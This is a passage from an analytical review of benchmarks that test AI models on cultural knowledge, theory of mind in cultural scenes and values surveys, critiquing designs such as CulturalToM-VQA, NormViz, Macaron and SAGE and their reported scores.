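Interpretation is the hardest of the three to isolate, because people disagree about it. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to predict which of nine emotions an artwork most often evokes in English, Chinese and Arabic speakers. For example, a picture of a solitary figure looking at the moon made Chinese speakers sad and the other two groups content. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 59% for English speakers, 42% for Chinese speakers and 32% for Arabic speakers. All three groups saw the same pictures, so poor visual recognition cannot explain the differences between these scores. But the most common emotion received only 70% to 76% of the votes within each group, so a person from the same culture would often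 have guessed wrong too.

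## Inferring what people in cultural scenes believe and feel

A young man who looks down while an older man talks to him might be shy, evasive or polite. Al Nazi and colleagues point out that steady eye contact with an elder signals confidence and respect in many Western settings, but is disrespectful in many East Asian, Indigenous and Middle Eastern cultures, where people look away to show deference. A viewer needs both theory of mind and knowledge of the custom to work out what the young man intends. Their benchmark, CulturalToM-VQA, released in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, tests whether models can infer beliefs, intentions and feelings rather than name artifacts. Several small open models score over 90% on it, but two of them score nearly as well without the images.

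### Pictures, tasks and levels

Human annotators chose 394 pictures from three existing collections: 221 from FindingEmo (emotional scenes gathered from the web), 90 from CulturalVQA, and 83 from CVQA (which covers 30 countries). Each picture had to show a culturally specific setting and people whose feelings, intentions or relationships a viewer could infer.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then described each picture, listed its emotional, mental and cultural cues, and used these notes to write questions with four options. It was instructed to keep descriptions of the picture out of the questions and to make the wrong options nearly right, for example by misreading a norm. The questions cover six tasks at four levels of complexity, from perceiving a simple feeling (level 1) to working out what one person thinks another believes (level 4).

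| Task | What the model has to infer | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state attribution | A basic emotion or desire, from a face or posture | 1–2 |
| False-belief reasoning | What someone who is wrong about the facts believes | 2–4 |
| Perspective coordination | What different people in the scene can see or know | 2–4 |
| Non-literal communication | What someone means by irony, a hint or a symbolic act | 3–4 |
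| Social norm violations | Whether someone has made a social error, given what they know | 3–4 |
| Multi-agent reasoning | What several people believe and intend at once | 4 |

After 40 hours of training on the cultures in the pictures, two annotators with a background in cultural studies reviewed the 7,092 questions that GPT-4.1 had written, and two senior researchers settled disagreements. The final set has 5,095 questions. The scheme allows 13 combinations of task and level, which would give 5,122 questions for 394 pictures, only 27 more than the final set. Most of the discarded questions may therefore have belonged to combinations outside the scheme, in which case the reviewers rejected very few for poor quality. Three raters still averaged 98% when they answered a sample of 481 of the remaining questions.

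### False beliefs in a still picture

Psychologists use false-belief tests to separate what a person believes from what is true. In the classic version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the tester asks where Sally will look for it. Children typically start to answer correctly at four or five. Younger children tend to choose the box, where the marble really is.

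A photograph cannot show a belief forming in this way. In CulturalToM-VQA, the picture shows the actual situation, and the question text provides what one of the people does not know. For the host in Guangzhou, the photograph might show her under her wedding portrait, and the text might include the detail that her aunt has been abroad and has not heard about the wedding. If the question is what the aunt believes, the tempting wrong option is that her niece has just married, because that is what the picture shows.

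A weakness of this design is that anyone who can reason about beliefs can infer the answer from the sentence about the aunt, without seeing the picture. A model might even do better without the picture, because the wedding portrait could distract it.

False-belief questions were the hardest of the six types, with scores from 19% to 83% across ten models. We can learn little about how models handle false beliefs from the lowest score, because random guessing among four options would score 25%. The highest score is more informative, because false beliefs make up about 23% of the questions and the best model overall scored 93.9%. If that model got at most 83% of the false-belief questions right, it must have averaged at least 97% on the rest.

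### Ten models and three prompts

Al Nazi and colleagues tested each model with three prompts: one asking for an immediate answer, one asking it to think step by step, and one asking it to list the relevant objects, attributes and relationships in the picture before answering.

| Model | Released | Direct answer | Step by step | Scene list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | May 2023 | 25.7% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
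| IDEFICS-9B | August 2023 | 21.0% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | August 2023 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | September 2023 | 43.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | January 2024 | 71.3% | 60.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | September 2024 | 15.8% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 93.9% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
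| Phi-4-multimodal | March 2025 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | August 2025 | 88.2% | 89.1% | 91.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped some of the weaker models a great deal and hurt others. It changed the scores of the four strongest models by at most about three points. Some of the large gains may have little to do with reasoning. Llama's score of 15.8% is well below the guessing rate, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable option letter. A longer prompt may have made its answers easier to score.

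Limiting the length of responses distorted the scores even more. When Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL reasoned step by step with a limit of 256 tokens (short chunks of text), they averaged 39% and 32%, because they often ran out of space before giving an answer. With 512 tokens, they scored 91% and 89%. The 256-token results alone would have suggested that reasoning made both models much worse at understanding people.

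All ten models are open, and the largest has about 11 billion parameters. Al Nazi and colleagues call the best of them "frontier models", which usually means the most capable systems available, but they did not test any of the leading commercial models. A larger model would need to gain only about four points to match the human raters, so its total score would not be very informative. Its score on false beliefs would be more useful.

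### The same questions without the pictures

The most important result comes from a control experiment in which three Qwen models answered the questions without any picture.

| Source of the pictures | Qwen-VL-Chat, without → with picture | Qwen2-VL, without → with picture | Qwen2.5-VL, without → with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | 39.8% → 60.9% | 93.5% → 93.6% | 94.6% → 95.7% |
| CVQA | 39.1% → 61.7% | 94.2% → 94.5% | 94.0% → 94.2% |
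| FindingEmo | 37.3% → 55.9% | 90.5% → 91.9% | 90.5% → 92.9% |

The oldest model relied on the images in CulturalToM-VQA, but they raised the two newer models' scores by at most two and a half points. A model could therefore score 94% on the benchmark while making almost no use of the images.

One possible explanation is that certain words give away the right answers. Al Nazi and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the words in the questions and options. It scored about 25%, no better than chance, so giveaway words are unlikely. But such a classifier cannot detect whether an option follows logically from the question. GPT-4.1 wrote both the questions and the answers, so the right option may also fit its question in ways that lead another language model to choose it.

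A model that answers correctly without the picture may still be reasoning rather than matching patterns. For example, if the text says that an aunt has not heard about her niece's wedding, the model can correctly infer that the aunt thinks her niece is single. This shows theory of mind with text, but not the ability to interpret a scene.

That defence does not apply to every question. In one, the model must identify the feeling a group of children share from their expressions and gestures. The options are disappointment, nervousness, confusion and "happiness together". Another is about how a boy sitting in a basin feels. Human annotators said that neither question could be answered without the picture. Without it, all three models answered that the children were happy and the boy was comfortable. The standard prompt asked for only an option letter, which left little room for a response such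 as "cannot tell".

Al Nazi and colleagues cite their raters as evidence that the questions require the pictures. Two raters agreed 76.7% of the time about whether a picture was necessary, but this figure could include cases where both said it was unnecessary. The researchers are more cautious in the revised version's list of limitations, where they describe the benchmark as a way to study how models combine pictures with social knowledge rather than a test that always requires the pictures.

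A model that guesses well without a picture may still use one when given it. A harder test of whether it does would be to change the picture and keep the question the same. If the tester replaced the happy children with a team that had just lost a match, a model that used the picture would change its answer.

### Do models choose the kindest answer?

"Happy" and "comfortable" are also the most pleasant options in those two questions. Al Nazi and colleagues warn that training models to be safe and agreeable may have made them prefer flattering interpretations of people, a tendency the researchers call *social desirability bias*. To measure it, they used a sentiment-rating program to find the most positive option in each question.

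Always choosing that option would give the right answer for 56% of questions on pictures from CulturalVQA and 45% on those from FindingEmo. The right answers skew towards pleasant ones partly because the team had removed offensive and stereotypical material.

Because of this skew, a model that answered all the CulturalVQA questions correctly would choose the most positive option 56% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL chose it at the same rate without pictures. Al Nazi and colleagues compare that rate with the 25% expected from random choice, which is misleading as evidence of bias.

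Errors are better evidence, because a model without a bias should make mistakes in both directions. On CulturalVQA pictures, when the most positive option was wrong and Qwen2.5-VL answered incorrectly, it chose that option 56% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The model made only about 60 mistakes on these pictures, so the estimate is rough, but the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point excess runs from 6 to 39 points, so the bias is probably real for them. On CVQA pictures, the excess was under five points and could be chance.

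Al Nazi and colleagues go further and write that the bias explains about 56% of the models' performance. This doesn't follow, because the kindest option being correct on about 56% of the questions doesn't show that the models chose it for its kindness. Without pictures, Qwen2.5-VL got only 5.4% of the CulturalVQA questions wrong. Even if all of those errors fell among the 44% of questions where the kindest option was wrong, the model would still have answered about 88% of that group correctly. A preference for kind answers can explain some of the model's mistakes, but not its 94.6% accuracy without pictures.

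A benchmark writer could remove the advantage of always choosing the most positive answer by making that answer correct in only a quarter of the questions. Using pairs of pictures would work even better. For example, "happiness together" would be right for the picture of the laughing children but wrong for the picture of the losing team. If a model had to answer both correctly to earn a point, it would score zero by always choosing the more positive answer.

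### Cultural failures and general ones

A model that gets a false-belief question wrong in a cultural scene may have trouble with the culture, with false beliefs, or with both. The evidence from CulturalToM-VQA points mostly to false beliefs. False-belief questions were the hardest across pictures from all over the world, and models have had similar trouble in tests that do not vary the culture. Al Nazi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 solved about 75% of standard false-belief tasks, roughly the level of a six-year-old. They also cite a test based on conversations among several people, in which GPT-4 scored 27% and humans 88%.

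The questions may also contain the cultural knowledge they are supposed to test. According to the task description, questions about social norm violations and non-literal communication include the relevant norm, so a model does not need to know it already. The questions about the children and the boy require no knowledge of any particular culture.

Al Nazi and colleagues also used the CVQA pictures to compare countries. The four strongest models usually scored above 95% on Colombia, France, Mexico and Romania. InternVL scored between 70% and 75% on Argentina and Russia, while Qwen2-VL answered every question about Russia correctly. These differences are hard to interpret because the 83 pictures cover at least nine countries, or about nine pictures per country at most. Several questions share each picture, so one confusing photograph could noticeably lower a country's score. There is also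 no obvious cultural reason why a model that can infer people's feelings in Mexico and Colombia should do worse in Argentina.

Matched scenes would help to tell the explanations apart. The tester would write the same story for two cultures, once with a character who knows the facts and once with a character who is mistaken. Suppose that a model's scores came out like this:

| | Character knows the facts | Character is mistaken | Cost of the false belief |
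|---|---|---|---|
| American birthday party | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Indonesian birthday party | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The model here has a general difficulty with false beliefs and a separate ten-point gap in its knowledge of Indonesia. If it instead scored 50% in the Indonesian false-belief scene, the false belief would lower its score by 35 points there and only 15 in the American scene. The model would then have an additional difficulty with reasoning from a mistaken person's point of view in a less familiar culture.

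The pictures would have to match too. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, 2026) found that models identified cultural concepts much less accurately when misleading geographical cues appeared with the picture, because their attention shifted to those cues. A famous landmark in only one scene could therefore produce a gap that has nothing to do with beliefs. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks describes a dataset built to measure social bias linked to the cultural setting visible behind a person, and pictures of this kind might be adapted for the comparison.

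People from both cultures should also answer the matched questions, because the two groups may not score equally. *Cultural prompting and Theory of Mind in LLMs* (van Sprang, 2025) notes that psychologists have found that children in different cultures develop theory of mind at different rates.

### Was it the first benchmark of its kind?

Al Nazi and colleagues originally described CulturalToM-VQA, fairly, as "one of the first" benchmarks for cross-cultural theory of mind. Earlier work had already tested theory of mind across cultures. The first version of the paper cites Multi-ToM, a 2024 benchmark of theory of mind in several languages. Van Sprang's bachelor's thesis, from July 2025, combined theory-of-mind tasks with *cultural prompting*, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group.

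Researchers had already tested theory of mind with more than text. *MuMA-ToM*, by Shi, Ye and colleagues, tests whether a model can infer mental states from what several people do and say. Al Nazi and colleagues also mention a set of 30 pictures involving deception or hidden motives, with open-ended questions about what the people intend. CulturalToM-VQA seems to be the first to combine pictures, varied cultural settings and questions about mental states at this scale. However, the strongest models tested on it hardly needed the pictures, so in practice it combines these elements less fully than it was designed to.

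### What NormViz adds

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to making the picture necessary for a correct answer. It contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and the pictures in each pair differ only in a culturally relevant detail. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a ceramic plate decorated with koi. One plate has four fish, which is offensive because a Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the other has three, which has no particular meaning. The model sees each picture separately, along with the name of the country, and has to classify the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

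The norms come from three existing text benchmarks. An image generator produced both pictures in 65% of the pairs, an editing model altered one picture to make the other in 28%, and the remaining 7% use real images from the web. The team recruited 212 annotators from the 16 countries, and three people judged each pair. Only 39% of the 8,456 candidate pairs passed this check.

Yerukola and colleagues tested 21 models, some larger and newer than those tested in CulturalToM-VQA. They also replaced the pictures with written descriptions, such as one of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model classified both members correctly.

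| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

Random guessing would get 11% of the pairs right (⅓ × ⅓), so the best models did only about twice as well as chance. Yerukola and colleagues also take the gap between the scores for single pictures and for pairs as a sign that models rely on shallow cultural associations. However, as with the paired questions in BLEnD-Vis, much of the gap arises because a model must get both pictures right to score on a pair.

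Removing the picture has a different effect here than in CulturalToM-VQA. GPT-5.2's score doubled when it had a description instead of a picture, so a large part of its difficulty was seeing or noticing the relevant detail. A description also makes the task easier because it mentions the upright chopsticks and leaves out most of the restaurant, so Yerukola and colleagues treat these scores as generous upper bounds.

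The kind-answer bias explains at most a small part of GPT-5.2's poor detection of offensive behaviour in pictures. The model scored 18 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the offensive cases and raises few false alarms. A general preference for kind judgements would produce such a low score, but the score rose to 57 when the model was given only descriptions. GPT-5.2 evidently does label behaviour as offensive when told what the behaviour is.

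Even with descriptions, GPT-5.2 got more than half of the pairs wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging behaviour by local norms is the hardest part of the task. Some of the errors may come from the labels. In 64% of the pairs, the model has to tell "meaningful" behaviour from "neutral" behaviour, and the line between them is less clear than the line between polite and rude. For example, one picture-editing instruction changes a red envelope to a yellow one, and it is debatable whether a yellow envelope is neutral. Only two of three annotators had to agree on a label, so a single annotator would not score 100% either.

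A training experiment supports this suspicion. Yerukola and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-VL-4B on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations, after filtering out the norms that appear in the test. Its score rose from 15% to 28%, above Gemini's. Qwen is unlikely to have learned the tested norms this way, so part of the gain probably came from learning how the benchmark uses its three labels.

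The differences between countries do not split simply between the West and the rest. Of the 21 models, 17 did worse on Kenya and on India than on the benchmark as a whole, and 16 did worse on Indonesia, but 15 also did worse on the United States. Few did worse on Brazil, Egypt or Argentina. Argentina was one of the weaker countries in CulturalToM-VQA, which is another reason not to read much into that result.

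NormViz tests only knowledge of norms. A model can learn that four fish are offensive in Japan without inferring what anyone in the scene knows or feels. A test could cover both by adding that the guest arrived in Japan last week and has never heard of the taboo, then asking what the guest intended and how the host feels. The host may well be uneasy about four fish but not about three, so the answer about the host depends on the picture. The guest meant to be kind in both cases, so a model that answered that the guest wanted to insult the host would be wrong about the guest's intention even though it had learned the custom.

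## Separating missing knowledge from failed reasoning

Suppose a user asks whether a set of four teacups would be a good present for a Japanese colleague, and the model answers yes. The model may lack the fact that four is unlucky in Japan, or it may give that fact correctly when asked but fail to connect it with the teacups. More training text about Japan would help with the first fault but might do nothing for the second. The best model tested on *CulturALL* (2026), a set of 2,610 deliberately difficult questions about realistic situations in 51 regions, got 44% right, but a single score like this doesn't show which fault is more common.

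### Three questions about one fact

To separate missing knowledge from failed reasoning, a tester can ask about a cultural fact alone, then ask a question that depends on it, and then repeat that question with the fact stated in the prompt.

| Fact alone | Inference without help | Inference with the fact supplied | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lacks the fact |
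| Right | Wrong | Right | The model has the fact but did not call it up |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot draw the inference |
| Wrong | Right | Right | None visible, though the model may have guessed or used another cue |

The errors Miao and colleagues found in units of measurement mostly fit the second row, since the stronger models could name the user's country but did not act on it.

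*CultureForest* comes closest to running the whole design. Each of its questions rests on three norms, such as the norm that bargaining is an acceptable and common way to negotiate in Afghanistan. The researchers count a model as knowing a norm only if it judges the norm true and a negated version false, so a model that agrees with everything gets no credit. They then compare a model's accuracy on questions where it knows at least two of the three norms with its accuracy on the others.

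Knowing the norms made almost no difference for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, but it made a clear difference at 4 billion. Among the leading models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy although it knew the smallest share of the norms. Stating all three norms in the prompt raised every model's score. The leading models gained similar amounts and kept their ranking. The researchers conclude that these models are now limited more by how well they use cultural knowledge than by how much of it they have.

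GPT-5.2's result is a good reason to doubt that knowledge fully explains performance. However, the norms are generalisations, and a cautious model might reject one because it has exceptions. The comparison is also imprecise, because a model counts as having the knowledge if it knows two of the three norms, even though it may have needed the third. The experiment that supplied all the norms is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

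### How many of these gifts are suitable?

In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) keep the form of a question constant while changing the culture. They wrote 100 templates with blanks and tagged each one with the reasoning it needs and the aspects of culture it covers. The tags include seven types of reasoning (mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial and multi-step) and 22 aspects of culture, from food to funerals. Native speakers from 20 countries filled in the blanks and wrote each question in English and in their own language. The wrong options had to be plausible within the same culture, so that a model could not simply rule out the foreign ones. Three other native speakers answered every question, and all three agreed 91% of the time on average.

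One template lists four gifts and asks how many are suitable for a friend's wedding. Here it is with two sets of invented examples, which are not from the benchmark itself:

| | A Chinese friend's wedding | A Japanese friend's wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gift 1 | 800 yuan in a red envelope: suitable | 30,000 yen in a decorated envelope: suitable |
| Gift 2 | A wall clock: unsuitable, because "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral" | 40,000 yen in a decorated envelope: unsuitable, because of the four |
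| Gift 3 | An umbrella: unsuitable, because the word sounds like "to part" | White handkerchiefs: unsuitable, because people associate them with mourning |
| Gift 4 | A set of red bedding: suitable | Kitchen knives: traditionally unsuitable, because they suggest cutting ties |
| Answer | Two | One |

The 21 models averaged 38% on this template. The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions, including one about provinces smaller than a given province (36%) and one about materials that craftspeople do not use for a traditional item (38%). The easiest include questions about the likely birthplace of someone with a given surname (93%) and the clothes to pack for a place in a given month (85%). Mathematical reasoning was the weakest type for 20 of the 21 models, and causal reasoning was usually the strongest. Elsetohy and colleagues explain that the mathematical questions require both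 rare local facts and an exact calculation, so an error in either makes the answer wrong.

Unreliable knowledge could produce low scores without any failure of arithmetic, though, because counting to four is easy. Suppose a model judges each gift correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It will judge all four correctly only 41% of the time. On the Chinese question, it will reach the right total about 51% of the time, because two opposite mistakes can cancel out. To find the cause of a wrong total, a tester would have to ask about each gift separately, a step Macaron does not include. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models struggle to combine several cultural facts than that they reason badly about numbers.

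The language pairs are more useful for finding the cause, because a model that answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Amharic probably has the fact and can draw the inference, at least in English. The largest drops from English were in Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. Across all local-language questions, the models averaged 49% in Amharic, where guessing would score about 42%, and 58% in Kyrgyz, compared with 78% in both Hindi and Chinese. On multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% in English to 43% in the local languages. Gemini 3 Flash, when it reasoned before answering, scored 89% or more in both, so language explains few of the errors the strongest models still make.

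Macaron also turns each question into a true statement and a false one. Open-weight models judged 57% of the statements correctly, but they judged both statements in a pair correctly only 18% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always answers "true" would get half of the statements right and none of the pairs, so some of these models were probably giving the same answer to both statements. This tendency is a third explanation for wrong answers, and more facts or better reasoning about culture wouldn't necessarily fix it. The models that reasoned before answering judged 78% of the statements and 62% of the pairs correctly, which is about what independent errors would produce.

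### Does longer reasoning help?

If a model lacks a fact, we would expect longer reasoning to help little. Someone who has never heard of the Chinese taboo against giving clocks as wedding presents can't discover it by thinking harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report results in *CultureScope* that seem to fit this expectation. They collected nearly 12,000 pieces of information about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures from websites and used a language model to turn them into about 44,000 questions. They then ran Qwen3-8B with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

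| Culture and language of the questions | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in English | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in Spanish | 71.3% | 73.4% |
| Chinese culture, in English | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Chinese culture, in Chinese | 83.8% | 89.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning helps only when a model has learned enough about the culture. But they inferred what Qwen knew about each culture from the large amount of Chinese text in its training data, rather than measuring it. The first and last rows start from almost the same score, yet the gains are 0.7 and 5.5 points. Missing knowledge does not explain that difference well, and the language of the questions may matter more. Zhang and colleagues also limited the models they ran themselves to 1,024 tokens of output, which may have cut off some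 answers, as with the short limits in CulturalToM-VQA.

They also compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not. On Chinese-language questions about Chinese culture, R1 scored 87% and V3 only 68%. But V3 scored 79% on the English questions about Chinese culture, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% on the Chinese ones. V3's low score in Chinese therefore seems more likely to come from the format of its answers or the grading than from a lack of reasoning.

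Extended reasoning helps some newer models and hurts others. In Macaron, it raised the overall score of Gemini 3 Flash from 84% to 87% and that of DeepSeek V3.1 from 69% to 75%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 76% to 71%. It also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on the true-or-false version of CultureForest from 53% to 49%. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one statement about life in Southeast Asia follows from another. When the prompt named the culture, asking for step-by-step reasoning produced worse results than asking for the answer alone. In one case, a model adapted for the region did not connect the scout uniforms that schools require with their wider social and religious use, which the researchers attributed to missing knowledge. They also suspect that step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to find a mismatch where there is none.

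Longer reasoning seems most likely to help when a model already has the relevant facts and the prompt directs it to them, as in the units experiment. A general instruction to think step by step may not direct the model to those facts.

### What a better score with added knowledge means

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest improvements. It introduces SAGE, a benchmark of 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish, built on 210 concepts from cultural scholarship. Some concepts correspond only partly across the two languages. The Chinese *guójiā*, for example, can be either *nación* or *estado* in Spanish. Others have no equivalent, such as *yuan*, which is roughly the affinity that brings people together and differs from *destino* ("destiny").

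The questions place a concept in a scene, such as a wedding or a discussion of a film, without naming the concept. Reviewers rejected questions that tested only recognition, such as what a red envelope means. Guo and colleagues asked the questions first with no explanation, then with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and then with a detailed account of how the cultures differ.

| Model | Chinese: none → definition → detailed account | Spanish: none → definition → detailed account |
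|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% → 85% → 91% | 40% → 75% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% → 49% → 85% | 25% → 35% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 55% → 89% | 32% → 48% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% → 38% → 35% | 13% → 32% → 31% |

Guo and colleagues infer that the models often have the cultural knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. The scores do not establish this, because a model that had never encountered *yuan* would also improve when given a definition. To test for prior knowledge, they would need to ask the models what *yuan* means without showing them a scene. The definition also both explains the concept and reveals that the scene is about it. Naming *yuan* without defining it would separate these two effects. If the name alone raised GPT-4o's score to 85%, the model must have known what *yuan* meant and missed its relevance.

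The detailed account may also nearly give away the answer. In one example from Guo and colleagues, every model failed when given the definition and succeeded only when the prompt explained the concept in that specific context.

Some of the starting scores are too low for missing knowledge to explain. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, random guessing would score about 26% overall, even with no marks for the short answers, but Llama 3 8B scored 10%. Guo and colleagues counted missing responses as wrong, so some of its improvement may have come from giving more usable answers. All seven models gained more in Chinese than in Spanish between no explanation and the detailed account, although Guo and colleagues write that the explanations helped more in Spanish. They do not give separate scores for concepts without an equivalent, so we cannot tell whether those were harder.

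Adding knowledge can also make a model's answers worse. Zhang and colleagues put one, two or three pieces of cultural information into the prompt. With too few, the models did worse than with none, and the number needed for improvement varied by model. This may be because a model treats the information it receives as complete. If the prompt for the Chinese wedding mentioned only the taboo on clocks, for example, a model might wrongly approve the umbrella. Arif and colleagues found a related weakness. Models accepted stated norms because of how the prompt presented them rather than because they were true, and were most vulnerable to errors in retrieved content. A tester who supplies knowledge therefore has to supply everything the question requires, or a wrong answer may result from the prompt.

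*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracted chains of if–then statements about subjects such as breakfast in Indonesia from large language models and gave them to smaller or weaker models, which then did better at cultural reasoning. This suggests that the weaker models had lacked something the larger ones contained. But the chains include inference steps as well as facts, so the gain does not show that the weaker models lacked only facts.

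### Visible and less visible customs

A model may also fail earlier, by not recognizing that something in the text is specific to a culture. *XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed et al., 2026) tests this with about 4,900 parallel sentences containing 1,098 culture-specific items, which a model has to identify and adapt for readers from another culture. In a sentence about carving the Thanksgiving turkey, for instance, it would have to identify the reference to the holiday and find a suitable counterpart for a Korean reader, perhaps the rice cakes that families eat at Chuseok. The benchmark sorts items by Hall's three levels of culture, so researchers can compare how models perform on observable practices and on implicit norms and values. Even the leading models were consistently weak at identifying and adapting some kinds of item.

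The less visible levels are not a reliable measure of reasoning. A rule about addressing one's elders can't be seen in a photograph, but a model's training data may include dozens of etiquette guides that state it. A model may still need to reason about a visible object, such as a white handkerchief, to work out why a bride's parents look unhappy to receive it. If scores fall from the visible to the invisible level, it may be because fewer people write about unspoken rules. Comparing results across tasks is more informative than comparing levels. If a model identifies Thanksgiving as culture-specific but chooses a poor substitute, it has detected the cultural element, and the tester can then check its knowledge of Korean holidays.

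### Is cultural reasoning a separate ability?

Some researchers think that all this evidence points to an ability that the field should define and test in its own right. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, define cultural reasoning as the capacity to choose and justify interpretations or actions that depend on a culture's norms, in a given place and context. They distinguish it from knowing cultural facts, from translation and from adopting the right tone. They list six signs of it:

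- applying the right local norm or procedure to a situation
- giving a reason that refers to that norm
- reconciling norms when more than one culture is involved
- allowing for differences within a culture
- interpreting figures of speech and rituals in context
- making the same choice when the question is reworded

Their best argument concerns people who live with several cultures at once. In Luxembourg, legislation is written in French, many families speak Luxembourgish at home, and many workers commute daily from France, Belgium and Germany. A model could have an accurate list of each group's customs and still not know which should take precedence when a Luxembourgish employee writes to a French manager, and adding more facts of the same kind would not settle it.

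Plum and colleagues also cite studies in which models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Some models recognised that countries differ in their values but gave the same advice anyway, and others had memorised a proverb but misread it in context. The clearest evidence is from NormAd, a benchmark of about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, the best model judged only about 82% of the stories correctly, compared with about 95% for people. Not knowing the norm cannot explain that gap. But the models did better on stories in which people followed the norm than on those in which someone broke it, so part of the gap may come from a tendency to approve of whatever the characters do. Stronger models have also appeared since.

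The opposing view is that most failures are gaps in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that cultural ability depends fundamentally on cultural knowledge and that deep reasoning does not reliably make up for missing knowledge. The scout-uniform error in SEA-NLI fits this view, and so do the large gains in SAGE, if taken at face value. GPT-4o reached 91% in Chinese once it had a full explanation, which suggests that few of its failures came from poor reasoning.

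Differences between countries are further evidence of missing knowledge. On the true-or-false version of CultureForest, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 46 points between its best and worst country or region. The questions have the same structure everywhere, so a general failure to reason from norms should lower all the scores by similar amounts, while a shortage of training text about particular places would lower some much more than others.

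But scarce training text may also affect how a model uses the facts it has. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models process cultural questions internally. The models first identified the topic, then the culture, and then an answer. For less-represented cultures, they identified the culture later and confused it with others more often. A model might therefore contain the right fact about Ethiopia and still answer with a fact about somewhere else.

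On balance, missing knowledge is a convincing explanation for many failures of small models and for failures on poorly documented places. For the leading models, the results from CultureForest and the units experiment suggest that failing to use knowledge is at least as important. Neither result shows a separate ability for *cultural* reasoning, because a model might be equally bad at using facts about tax law. Models also find false-belief questions hard whatever the culture. Meeting the criteria that Plum and colleagues propose would not show such an ability either, because a response needs to meet only one of them, and a model could meet the first by reciting a memorised procedure. The evaluation they outline, in which annotators mark a model's descriptions of norms as true or untrue, mostly measures knowledge.

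An invented custom would make a better test. The prompt could describe a fictional island where only guests who have lost a parent may bring white flowers, and then ask what the other guests will infer when a woman arrives with some. No model can have memorised the answer, and the prompt contains every fact needed to work it out. The tester would then ask the same kind of question about a real custom, with the norm supplied, and about an office rule on who may use the side entrance. A model that handles the office rule well but fails on both customs would have the specific weakness that Plum and colleagues describe. If it fails only on the real custom, something it learned in training is probably interfering with the norm in the prompt.

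## Answering values questionnaires as people from another country

Unlike questions that test knowledge or reasoning, a question such as how important religion is in your life has no correct answer. To test a model on values, researchers give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already filled in, tell it to answer as someone from one of those countries, and measure how closely its answers match theirs. Telling a model which country to answer for, known as cultural prompting, often brings its answers closer to the target country's, but how much closer depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and calculate the score.

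### From a survey question to a score

The most common questionnaires are the World Values Survey and Hofstede's Values Survey Module. The latest wave of the World Values Survey collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Hofstede's module has 24 questions, and formulas turn a country's average answers into scores on six dimensions. These include individualism and *power distance*, which concerns relations between bosses and employees and between citizens and government.

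A typical prompt contains the question and its answer scale. In an example from *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the model must rate the importance of religion from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important") and reply with only the number. Researchers vary the person the model is told to answer as. The prompt may name only a country, as in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023): "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Or it may add an age, a social class and other details.

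Which model looks better can depend on the choice of score. Suppose that 60% of people in a country choose answer A and 40% choose B.

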